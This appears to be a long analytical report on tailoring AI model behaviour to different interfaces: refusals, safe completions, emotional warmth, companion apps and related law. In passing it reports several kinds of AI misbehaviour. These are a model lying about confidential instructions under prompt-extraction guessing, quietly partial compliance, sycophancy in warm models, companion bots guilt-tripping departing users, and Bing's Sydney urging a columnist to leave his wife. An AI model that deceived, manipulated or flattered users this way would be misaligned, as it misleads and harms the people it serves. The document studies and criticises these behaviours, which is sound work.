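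These are statements of intent, and "non-beneficial" leaves a lot to judgment. Someone who accepts an offer to turn a menu into a shopping list and then goes shopping has clearly benefited. Someone who accepts four offers in a row about the history of the fish knife may have enjoyed it or wasted their time. Counting accepted offers doesn't distinguish these cases. A company could learn more by removing the offers for a random group of users and comparing how many people in each group finish their tasks. If the users who still get offers have longer conversations but don't finish more tasks, the offers are mostly prolonging use.

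People may mind unrequested help less when they have set the terms for it. Luo and colleagues asked 66 people to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a red car. Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost a cent every second, plus a charge for help. In one mode, help came when the player pressed a button. In the other, it came automatically after a period of inactivity that the player chose in advance. The same algorithm supplied the moves in both modes.

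Players performed about equally well in the two modes, but those who used the timer had a more positive view of the AI, even when they finished with little money. The help consisted of moves on a board, so the result may not apply to questions in a chat. Luo and colleagues also cite a study by Kuang and colleagues in which people evaluating the usability of products preferred an AI's suggestions to appear right after a possible problem, although the timing did not significantly affect their overall performance.

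Both results suggest offering help when someone seems stuck, instead of after every answer. A coding tool could wait until the same test has failed twice before offering to look for the cause. A chat app has less information about what the person is doing, but it could let them turn off follow-up offers. When a person says goodbye, OpenAI wants the model to just say goodbye back, unlike some companion apps, which try to keep people from leaving.

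## Refusing a request in different interfaces

In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. In the approved reply, the model declines, then offers information on appealing the insurer's decision, finding a patient advocate or contacting the hospital's billing department. OpenAI counts a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation, because there is nothing wrong with wanting a claim paid.

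The model must decide whether to help with the forged signature and, if not, how to word the refusal. The interface clearly matters to the wording. Three offers of further help suit a chat window, but they would take too long on a smart speaker and could crash a program that receives them. It is harder to say whether the interface should affect the decision to refuse, since a forged signature does the same damage wherever the instructions came from.

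OpenAI's levels of authority mostly separate whether a model should refuse from how it should refuse. The ban on detailed instructions for illicit or dangerous activities is a root rule, which no developer, user or system message can override. The advice on refusing helpfully is only a guideline, so context can change it. Some limits, such as the one on erotica, are system-level rules. OpenAI can vary these by product or by the user's age, but developers and users can't change them.

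Some refusals are about a product's purpose rather than harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports news because the developer built it for cooking. This kind of refusal can reasonably differ between products. The user loses little, because they can find sports news almost anywhere else.

### The forged signature in several interfaces

On a search page, the system can refuse by showing no AI summary, as Google did for the liver blood test search. This is the mildest kind of refusal because the user still gets the web results. Omitting the summary would also be acceptable for the signature request, though a short summary of how to follow up on a slow claim would be more useful.

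A smart speaker has no results to fall back on. "I can't help with that" takes two seconds to say, but the listener can't tell whether the speaker misheard, lacks the feature or has a rule against it. Someone who assumes it misheard will repeat the question more loudly. This version takes about seven seconds:

> I can't help copy a doctor's signature, but your insurer can tell you why the claim is slow.

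Repeating the request in a refusal takes a smart speaker five extra seconds, but it shows the user that the device heard correctly. Everyone in the kitchen also hears the request, so a vaguer refusal may be kinder when the subject is embarrassing.

In a chat app, the model can explain why it is refusing and suggest alternatives, and the person can reply. For example, if the person says their doctor did sign a form but the scan was illegible, the model can help write a request for a new copy.

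Now suppose the person asks an agent, a model that can act on their behalf, to complete the claim form and submit it with a copied signature. The agent would then be committing the forgery itself. It can instead fill in the other fields, leave the signature blank and tell the person that it has not sent the form. Telling them matters most, because someone who believes the claim was submitted may miss the deadline. If the agent can foresee the problem, it should raise it before starting, because stopping partway may leave the person worse off than refusing the whole task. For example, they could end up with a flight booked but no hotel.

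### Refusing within a required format

When a developer or user requires a particular format, OpenAI wants the model to refuse within that format if it provides a way to do so. Otherwise, the model should break the format and refuse in ordinary text.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for detailed steps for mailing someone anthrax, written in iambic pentameter. The approved reply refuses in verse, and "I can't help with that" counts as a violation. Following the requested format matters little for verse, but it is valuable in programmatic use, where it keeps a refusal inside the JSON that the software expects.

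In the other example, the user demands a YES or NO answer about whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. Either answer could disclose something private, and someone could work out the whole number by asking enough of these questions. The model therefore breaks the format and explains why it can't answer. The refusal reveals nothing about the number, because the model would refuse whatever the first digit was.

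OpenAI does approve a false "NO" in one unusual case. A system message bans the word "delve" and marks the instruction as strictly confidential, and a user tries to discover the wording by guessing parts of it. If the model refuses only when a guess is right, the refusal confirms the guess. OpenAI prefers an open refusal to a lie, but prefers a lie to revealing confidential information. The lie seems avoidable, though, because if the model refused every question about the wording of its instructions, right and wrong guesses would get the same reply. OpenAI uses this reasoning to approve a plain refusal of the first question in the same example.

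These examples date from 2025, so developers who rely on them should check the current text. The advice on refusing helpfully was among the style rules, most of which OpenAI dropped in October 2026. The limits themselves look more stable, because Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's red lines, its short list of firmest commitments, were unchanged and that the order of authority was essentially the same.

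### From hard refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed how its models refuse in 2025, starting with GPT-5. Its older models typically gave a *hard refusal*, a short statement that they couldn't help. Newer ones usually give a *safe completion*, in which they briefly explain why they can't answer in full and then help as far as they safely can. If someone asks how to make methamphetamine, for example, the model can describe the drug in general terms, including its dangers and legal status, but must leave out quantities, temperatures and times. OpenAI still allows a plain refusal when a user states an illicit purpose outright.

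*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains the training behind the change. Refusal training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or decline. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both harmful and legitimate uses, because the model has to guess which use the person intends. Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for being helpful, either directly or by suggesting something safer, and penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity.

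The new training made models safer on dual-use requests and considerably more helpful, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The remaining mistakes were also less severe. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the training caused the improvement.

Judging the answer rather than the user's intent should help most in query-answer settings. A five-word search gives little evidence of why someone is searching, so a system that depends on guessing intent will often guess wrong. But a safe completion is hard to fit into a search summary, which has room for perhaps one clause about what it leaves out.

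*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for adding explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. A company could use this kind of method to adapt refusals to an interface.

### How people react to a refusal

Before safe completions existed, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied how people react when a model denies a request because it lacks the ability or a policy forbids it, in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. People found denials without a reason particularly frustrating. The study did not vary people's motives for asking, so it couldn't show whether someone with a bad motive reacts differently from someone with a good one.

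Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied both. They recruited 480 people in the US and had each of them rate eight responses, for 3,840 ratings in all. The requests were neutral on the surface, such as one for classic jokes that had stood the test of time. The researchers gave each participant a motive to imagine. For the jokes, it was either compiling a light-hearted coffee table book or finding material to offend people with. GPT-4o had written five kinds of response in advance:

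| Response | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and stops |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives the reason |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information and never mentions declining |
| Full compliance | Answers the request |

Participants liked full compliance best, even when they imagined a harmful motive. Of the other four types of response, they disliked direct refusal most. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirection fell in between, with explained refusals rated slightly better.

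The motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall. The ratings depended most on whether the response matched what the participant expected. In one odd exception, participants imagining a harmful motive reacted worse to a justified refusal than those imagining an innocent one did to an unjustified refusal. The researchers couldn't check how well participants stayed in role, so this result needs caution.

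The study shows that people dislike hearing "no", but not that they are better off without it, which isn't enough reason for models to copy the winning style. That style, partial compliance, created what Zheng and colleagues call "an illusion of compliance". For the signature request, the model might explain why insurers need signatures without saying that it had held anything back. People may rate such an answer well because they don't know what they are missing. None of the five styles combined general information on the topic with an open statement that something was missing, which would be closer to a safe completion.

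Participants in the study saw one response and could not reply, which makes the experiment more like a search summary than a chat. Withholding information without saying so does the most harm in this kind of interface, because the person has no later turn in which to discover the omission.

The researchers tested nine language models, which used partial compliance less than the other kinds of refusal. The reward models they tested often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked direct refusal first in harmful contexts. All nine language models predate GPT-5, so newer ones may behave differently.

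### Should the threshold depend on the interface?

One good argument for refusing more readily in some interfaces than in others is that a conversation reveals more about the person's purpose than a search query does. OpenAI illustrates this with two requests for the volume of a sphere with a radius of one meter. If a user only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb that size, the model should give the formula with a brief safety note. If the user wants help building the bomb and needs to know how much explosive to buy, it should refuse, even though the arithmetic is the same. In a search box, both people might type only "volume of sphere radius 1 m".

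A longer exchange can also count in the person's favor. Someone who has spent ten messages discussing their shop is probably asking about shoplifting methods to prevent theft. They could have invented the shop, but OpenAI accepts this risk. It treats such a lie as misuse by the person, not misbehavior by the model, and it can act against the account. It also forbids the model to ask about someone's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. That seems sensible, since a person with bad intentions can lie.

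An interface that allows follow-up messages lets users correct a mistaken refusal, but it also lets dishonest users split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts.

A different advantage of professional tools is that the company may know who its users are. Suppose an answer does one unit of good when given to an honest person and 500 units of harm when given to someone who will misuse it. Answering is worthwhile if fewer than about one request in 500 comes from a misuser. A public chat app should refuse if 50 in every 10,000 of these requests come from misusers. For a hospital tool that only staff can log in to, the rate might be 2 in 10,000, so it should answer.

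The hospital tool has fewer misusers, so the same information does less total harm there, even if each misuser does as much harm as in the chat app. This answers the usual objection that the same information does the same harm wherever it appears. A stronger objection is that people can move from the chat app to the hospital tool. Suppose the 50 people whom the chat app turned away try to get into the hospital tool. Once 18 of them succeed, the harm there outweighs the good, and the hospital tool should refuse as well. The lower threshold therefore depends on a login that keeps them out. A line in the system prompt saying that all users are doctors doesn't help if anyone can sign up.

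The size of the harm matters even more. If one misuse did a million units of harm instead of 500, two misusers in 10,000 would be far too many. So it makes sense for OpenAI to apply its rules on weapons in every interface. Its 2025 text allows no "good cause" exception for such material, even for research that seems legitimate. At the other extreme, if the information is on the first page of any search, refusing prevents little harm in any interface. The interface should matter mainly between these extremes.

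An AI should be stricter about refusing when it works as an agent, because its output is an action. A person who reads how to delete a colleague's files may still decide not to, while an agent with access can delete them in seconds. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Model Spec adds that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. An agent that refuses to copy a signature therefore shouldn't ask a second agent to do it.

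Companies already vary some of their rules by product. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages developers who use the API to do the same but doesn't require it, because the commitment may not make sense everywhere, such as in a spelling tool that doesn't need to discuss gas leaks. But the developer of a home-repair app could also leave that information out, and users might not realize that ChatGPT would have provided it.

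It is easier to justify making an interface stricter than making it more permissive. Honest users who are refused too often in one product can usually go elsewhere, though some may not know that they should. But a product that refuses too little gives the people the company most wants to keep out a reason to use it. A company that makes an interface more permissive should be able to explain what it can tell about users there that it can't tell in other interfaces, and how it keeps everyone else out.

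### How refusals go wrong

A silent omission is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose someone searches a local services app for a needle exchange, where people who inject drugs can get clean needles. A filter removes anything related to drugs, so the app returns an empty list and the person concludes that their town has no needle exchange. A message such as "This app doesn't list drug services" would at least let them know to look elsewhere. When local law requires OpenAI to remove content it would otherwise provide, the company wants every affected response to state what kind of information is missing and why. The same practice would help when content is removed because of company policy.

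Omissions are hard to detect because users don't complain about results they don't know exist. A developer can look for omissions by searching for things that certainly exist and checking for empty results. Rephrased searches in the logs can also be a clue.

*‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) analyzes the language of chatbot refusals and finds that they open with an apology but then tend to raise the moral stakes. In OpenAI's example of a bad refusal, the model lectures a user who asked for racist jokes, saying it can't "in good conscience condone racism" and reminding the user to be kind. The approved reply declines in two short sentences and offers jokes that don't demean anyone.

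When an AI lectures the user while refusing a request, a chat user can ignore the lecture or argue with it. In a query box, the lecture may be the entire answer, and people with innocent reasons for asking receive it too. One sign of this in the logs is that users repeat the question with a justification, such as "for a novel" or "I'm a nurse."

In programmatic use, a refusal can break the software that receives it. Suppose a forum uses a model to label posts as "fine", "rude" or "hateful". The model reads an especially vile post and returns "I can't help with that." The software might crash, resend the post repeatedly, or treat the unknown label as "fine" and publish the post. These errors would affect the kind of posts that the filter is meant to catch.

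Refusing is usually a mistake here. OpenAI lets its models classify, translate or reformat most objectionable material that a user supplies, partly because content moderation depends on it. A model can still refuse by mistake, so the developer should add a fourth label, "refused", and send those posts to a human moderator.

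## How much emotional engagement is appropriate

In the companion app, a user asks the ibuprofen question late at night, between complaints about their sister. The medical advice should be the same as anywhere else, but the model also has to decide how to respond to the complaints.

A model could stop at *courtesy*, which means being polite and getting on with the task. It could show *empathy* by acknowledging what the person seems to feel and adjusting its reply. Or it could offer *companionship*, where the relationship is itself a reason to talk and the person expects the model to remember them. Empathy takes more judgment than courtesy because a model can misread a mood. Companionship can comfort a lonely person, but it can also take the place of other people.

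| Interface | Reasonable default | Why offer more | Why hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search summary | Courtesy | The query may mention a death or an illness | The person can't reply, and sympathy uses up space |
| Work tool | Courtesy | Someone may be upset about a mistake or a deadline | Coworkers may read the output |
| General chat app | Empathy when the person brings up a feeling | People do bring personal problems to it | Most conversations are about something else |
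| Companion app | Steady warmth | The person came for company | Dependence is most likely here |

In the companion app, the model might write:

> I'd hold off on the ibuprofen until you've checked with a pharmacist, because it can harm your kidneys if you take it with some blood pressure tablets. What are yours called? And I'm sorry about your sister. That sounds like a miserable phone call.

The safety advice comes first, and the sympathy is about something the person described. "Please be careful, I'd be lost without you" would also be warm, but it would give the person a reason to worry about the model.

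Few people seem to want company from a general assistant. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that emotional or personal conversations, such as requests for relationship advice, made up 2.9% of Claude app use. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. A model that treated every user as lonely would therefore almost always be wrong.

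These are shares of conversations, though, and the share of people who have such conversations could be much higher. Someone who asks about spreadsheets thirty times and about a divorce once counts as only one emotional conversation out of thirty-one. Anthropic also found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. That could mean most requests were reasonable, or that Claude was too agreeable.

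### OpenAI's guidance for adults

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the more specific October 2025 version, the model should by default sound like a colleague, not a close personal friend, and write replies that a user could show to a coworker, teacher or doctor. Users can change this default by writing differently. If a user opens with "yooooooooo", the model should reply "Yo! What's up?", but the same reply to "Hello." would violate the spec.

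OpenAI also wants the model to be engaging. In one example, a new birdwatcher describes small yellow birds that dart away too quickly to identify. OpenAI rejects a correct but businesslike reply as "transactional" and another as overeager because it asks one question after another. The approved reply suggests warblers or goldfinches, describes the goldfinch's bouncing flight and asks where the person saw the birds. The reply that OpenAI calls transactional would be better in a search summary.

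The model should respond naturally to small talk without pretending to have feelings. When a user says they are a bit sad and asks how the model is doing, OpenAI approves a reply in which the model says it is "chugging along as always" and turns the conversation back to the user. OpenAI rejects both a joke about cosmic rays getting the model down and a flat statement that a language model has no feelings.

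Another example is harder to defend. When a user tells the model that it is their favorite AI, the approved reply includes "it means a lot". The phrase is harmless between colleagues, but a companion app user who has grown attached to the model may take it literally.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". It forbids the model from having any relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for relationships with other people. If a user says they feel lonely tonight, the model can say it is sorry and offer to talk, but it shouldn't say that it wishes it could hold them or that talking to them makes it happy. If a user wants to give up on their friends, the model can sympathize, but it should suggest talking to one of them or to someone else the user trusts.

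This section has root authority, while the advice to sound like a colleague is only a guideline. A developer who builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can therefore ask for a more affectionate manner, but can't ask the model to draw users away from their friends. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a character who says "I missed you" every evening, which doesn't tell users to drop their friends but may make it easier to do so.

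The 2025 text already let users adjust the default style, and Cornelißen reports that under OpenAI's October 2026 revision, style should follow their preferences more closely. This works well for emoji and jokes but less well for emotional closeness, because the people most at risk of depending on a model may be the ones who ask for the most affection. A limit on closeness therefore has to hold even when the user wants more.

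A minimum level of care should also apply in every interface. If someone writes that they might kill themselves, OpenAI's 2025 text tells the model never to change the subject or end the conversation. The approved reply responds to what the person said, encourages them to contact someone they trust, and gives crisis numbers for their country. OpenAI rejects a reply that opens with "I am not a therapist", even though that reply also provides a hotline.

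A coding tool should respond with the same care if a developer writes this between two bug reports. A search page can't continue the conversation, so it should put the crisis number first. A smart speaker should say the number slowly and offer to repeat it.

Recognizing distress depends partly on training. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts to detect signs of distress more accurately. Before that, ChatGPT passed the sensitive parts of conversations to slower reasoning models. Later that month, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, which a model can reinforce over a long chat by agreeing too readily.

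### Stricter rules for teenagers

*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced OpenAI's first set of principles for users under 18, covering ages 13 to 17. The model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive roleplay with these users. If there is a credible risk of harm, it should encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult and make clear that AI can't replace real-world care.

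The August 2026 revision also covers affection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The app also reminds them to take breaks and consistently identifies ChatGPT as an AI. Teenagers can still choose accent colors and voice variations, which OpenAI presents as a way to make the app feel personal without resembling a human relationship.

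Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues from a model that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it". This approach is more practical than a general instruction not to be too close, because a reviewer can check a transcript for phrases it would rule out, such as "it means a lot".

The rules depend on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI estimates ages rather than verifying them, and moves people into the teen version if the estimate is under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the warmer assistant and has little reason to complain, while an adult mistaken for a teenager probably notices that the assistant is less warm.

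### What OpenAI and MIT measured

Much of the concern about companionship is about its effects over weeks, which a study of single replies can't show. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomized trial and an analysis of how people use ChatGPT.

Fang, Liu and colleagues describe the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive, engaging voice. Within each mode, some had personal conversations based on daily prompts, some had non-personal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and collected more than 300,000 messages. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional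 dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. A more human-sounding interface was therefore not always worse for people.

Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. This suggests that a company can't prevent dependence just by keeping its assistant off personal subjects, since someone can come to rely on a chatbot for every small decision without telling it how they feel.

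The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, in every mode and type of conversation. But the researchers assigned the mode and type of conversation, not the amount of use, so heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off overall. Participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for three hours every night.

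In the second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence. The classifiers analyzed only what people wrote, so they could not measure how people felt afterwards.

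Averages across all users will mostly hide emotional dependence in a small minority. If a new personality pleases 99% of users and deepens the dependence of the other 1%, the satisfaction score will probably go up. A company should therefore look separately at its heaviest users before and after such a change. A model can't reliably detect dependence from one message, but the app can record that someone has been talking for four hours and respond to that directly.

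### Personality in search

A friendly manner in a search tool can affect whether people believe its answer, even though few of them want a relationship with it.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 people in the US about using ChatGPT and Google for search. Of these, 113 used both every day, while 60 used Google daily and ChatGPT less often. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5:

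| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is humanlike, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.54 | 2.38 |

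All four differences were statistically significant. The third row is the most worrying, though 3.52 is only about halfway between neutral and agreement. People can also easily accept "incorrect information" in a survey, where doing so has no consequences. The same people might answer differently about a drug dose. The survey can't show whether using ChatGPT every day makes people more tolerant of errors or whether tolerant people are more likely to use it every day.

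Experiments can separate the effect of how an answer is written from the effect of who reads it. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, a study of conversational search, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of a chatbot answering three questions, about landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each answer the way someone high or low in one of the "Big Five" personality traits would put it, while keeping the facts. Each participant saw a high, a low and an unmodified version for a single trait, and rated how credible the information was from 1 to 7.

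| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |

Every difference except the one for openness was significant. The researchers had expected outgoing chatbots to be more credible, since other studies had found that people like them, but participants found them less credible. A second analysis used participants' own impressions of each chatbot's personality. In that analysis, conscientiousness predicted credibility nearly four times as strongly as agreeableness did, and the effect of extraversion fell just short of significance.

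For a search tool, being careful seems to matter much more than being friendly. The conscientious answers gave exact measurements and reminded travelers to book tours ahead. They also contained more information (208 words on average, compared with 141 for the careless ones), so part of their advantage was probably deserved.

The result for agreeableness needs similar caution because the disagreeable answers were sour rather than neutral. One called the film "a lesson in why it's not a waste to care about old myths". The comparison shows that people trust a pleasant chatbot more than a sour one, which is weaker evidence for adding warmth to a plain answer. The participants also read about everyday topics and couldn't reply, so the results may not hold for medical questions or long conversations.

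Byeon and colleagues recommend that chatbots avoid language that suggests uncertainty, because the neurotic versions lost credibility by expressing worry about every step of the recipe. A designer who applied this advice to every answer would remove the hedges that help people know when to check.

Friendliness might at least encourage people to check sources. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people read a chat about coffee and heart health. Some saw a friendly version with emoji and jokes, and the others saw a scientific version with statistics and technical terms. One of the chat's three answers contained an error, and each answer linked to two pages with accurate information.

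Participants who used the friendly version loaded the source pages more often, but didn't click significantly more of the links. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they agreed with the chatbot, how much they trusted it, how satisfied they were or how many questions they got right.

The increase in page loads is fragile. Two-thirds of the participants never clicked a link, and four people who each loaded pages more than 20 times accounted for over 40% of all loads. The pattern also changed with *health literacy*, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy checked more with the friendly version, while people with low health literacy checked more with the scientific one, perhaps because they found it hard to follow.

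Degachi and colleagues suggest varying the persona with the system's confidence, for example by using a warmer tone with less health-literate readers when confidence is high. But readers have no way of knowing that a cooler tone means they should check the answer, so it would be clearer to state the uncertainty in words.

### Warmth and mistakes

A warm manner matters more in search if it changes the answers as well as the wording. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether it does. They trained five models to write warmer replies, then compared them with the originals on tasks with right answers, including factual and medical questions.

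The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and the problem was worst when the user sounded sad. They did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a company that relied on those would have missed the change. Training models to be colder didn't cause the same drop in accuracy, which suggests that the warmth was responsible rather than the extra training.

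Some users of companion apps are likely to be sad and to believe something false. For example, the person with the difficult sister might write, "I feel awful tonight, and one ibuprofen can't hurt with my tablets, right?" A model that has learned to comfort people may be more likely to say yes.

This doesn't prove that every warm model is unreliable, because the researchers used only one way of training for warmth. A developer could reward accuracy alongside warmth, or settle the facts first and adjust the tone afterwards, much as Byeon and colleagues did when they had GPT-4 rewrite finished answers. The developer should test the model with emotional messages as well as neutral ones. Warmth adds little to a search summary, so it is hardly worth the risk there.

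### Bing Chat and GPT-4o

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat on February 7, 2023, as a new way to search the web through conversation. Some people had very long conversations with it. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife.

Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns per day. A few days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it kept loosening them over the following months.

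The cap made the product more like a query-answer setting, where the model had behaved better, but it didn't improve the model's judgment. The cap was a sensible emergency measure, and according to Microsoft most people found what they wanted within five turns. But it also cut off people with long, ordinary research questions. A company that adds a chat window to a search page should expect some people to use it as a chat app.

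OpenAI had the opposite problem in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question".

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. According to its release notes, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22, 2026, and "more measured and grounded in tone" on February 10. Three days later, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people, and only paying users could choose it.

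OpenAI made no change to the API at the time, so developers could keep using GPT-4o in their own software. If the model had disappeared there too, an invoice program would have needed new testing, but such a program has no emotional attachment to the model. People using the chat app did feel a loss, and they had no say over when it happened.

The complaints show that people were attached to GPT-4o, but not whether the attachment was good for them. Some may have gotten real support from it, and others may have been better off without it. Either way, a company that makes a general assistant affectionate should expect that taking the affection away will hurt some people. It is safer to start with a manner the company can keep up from one model to the next. When it has to retire a model people are attached to, it can at least give them plenty of notice.

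### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

A goodbye is a good test of whether a chatbot's warmth serves the person, because they have just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 farewells in six of the most popular companion apps. The chatbots responded to more than a third of these farewells with emotional pressure, for example by making the person feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though physically holding them back.

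The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased how much people engaged with the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. A company that counted messages would have recorded this as success. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so they may not be good for business in the long run.

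One of the six apps, which was designed for wellbeing, showed no sign of these tactics, so companion apps can avoid them. A companion can still be warm without them, for example by replying "Sleep well, I hope tomorrow is easier." The same standard applies in a general chat app. In a work tool, the model need not comment on the person's leaving at all.

### How the law draws the line

Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots as a distinct kind of product. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a *companion chatbot* as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions.

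The operator of such a chatbot must tell people that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

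The law exempts several kinds of product:

- Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance.
- Video game characters that discuss only the game and can't talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- Stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response.

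These exemptions roughly match the differences between interfaces, but they depend on what a product does rather than what the company calls it. A customer service bot that also chats about a caller's divorce may no longer be used "only" for customer service. A smart speaker could lose its exemption if an update lets it remember last night's conversation and ask how the person is feeling.

A general chat app is the hardest case. Its company may sell it as an assistant, but the law's definition depends on what the system is *capable* of, and an app with a memory and a warm manner can plausibly sustain a relationship. The exemption for productivity doesn't obviously apply, because people also use the app for other things. A cautious company would assume the law covers its app.

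New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, makes a similar distinction. Under its definition, a companion remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must remind all users, not only minors, that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Other states took up similar bills in 2026, so a company should check the current rules wherever it has users. It should check again before adding memory or a more affectionate voice, since either could make an exempt product count as a companion.

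## Whether one trained character can serve every interface

A company that runs a search page, a coding tool and a companion app wants different behavior in each. It could train a separate model for every product, or train one model and adjust it for each. Either way, it has to decide how to handle *trained character*, the stable values, dispositions and manner that training gives a model before anyone adds a system prompt.

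A nurse can be brisk in an emergency and chatty at a bedside, and patients would worry only if the nurse's honesty changed too. For a model, one question is whether its values should stay fixed while its manner varies across interfaces. Another is whether training can produce such a model, since a company may want fixed values and fail to get them.

### Sorting manner from substance

Two answers differ in *manner* if the difference affects only how they come across, as differences in length, warmth and format usually do. They differ in *substance* if the difference affects what the person comes to believe, what harm the model will help with, or whether the model acts in the person's interest. Manner can vary freely between interfaces, but a difference in substance needs a reason.

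Some cases can't be decided from the labels alone. Cutting the ibuprofen answer from 138 words to 25 changes its length, but it also changes the substance if it removes the warning about kidneys, because someone may then take a tablet they would otherwise have avoided.

Anyone with access to both interfaces can run this test:

1. Send the same request through both and list the differences between the answers.
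2. For each difference, ask whether a sensible person would believe or do anything important differently because of it. If not, it is manner.
3. If so, look for a fact about the setting that could explain it, such as who will read the output.
4. Accept the difference if the same values, applied to that fact, would produce it. Otherwise treat it as a fault.

The last two steps are needed because fixed values don't always produce the same answer. Cornelißen describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant. The model can use this information in a private reply to her, but it must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Respecting her privacy in both cases means disclosing different things to different readers.

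| Difference between two interfaces | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chat app opens with a greeting and the API returns bare JSON | Manner | Nobody would act differently |
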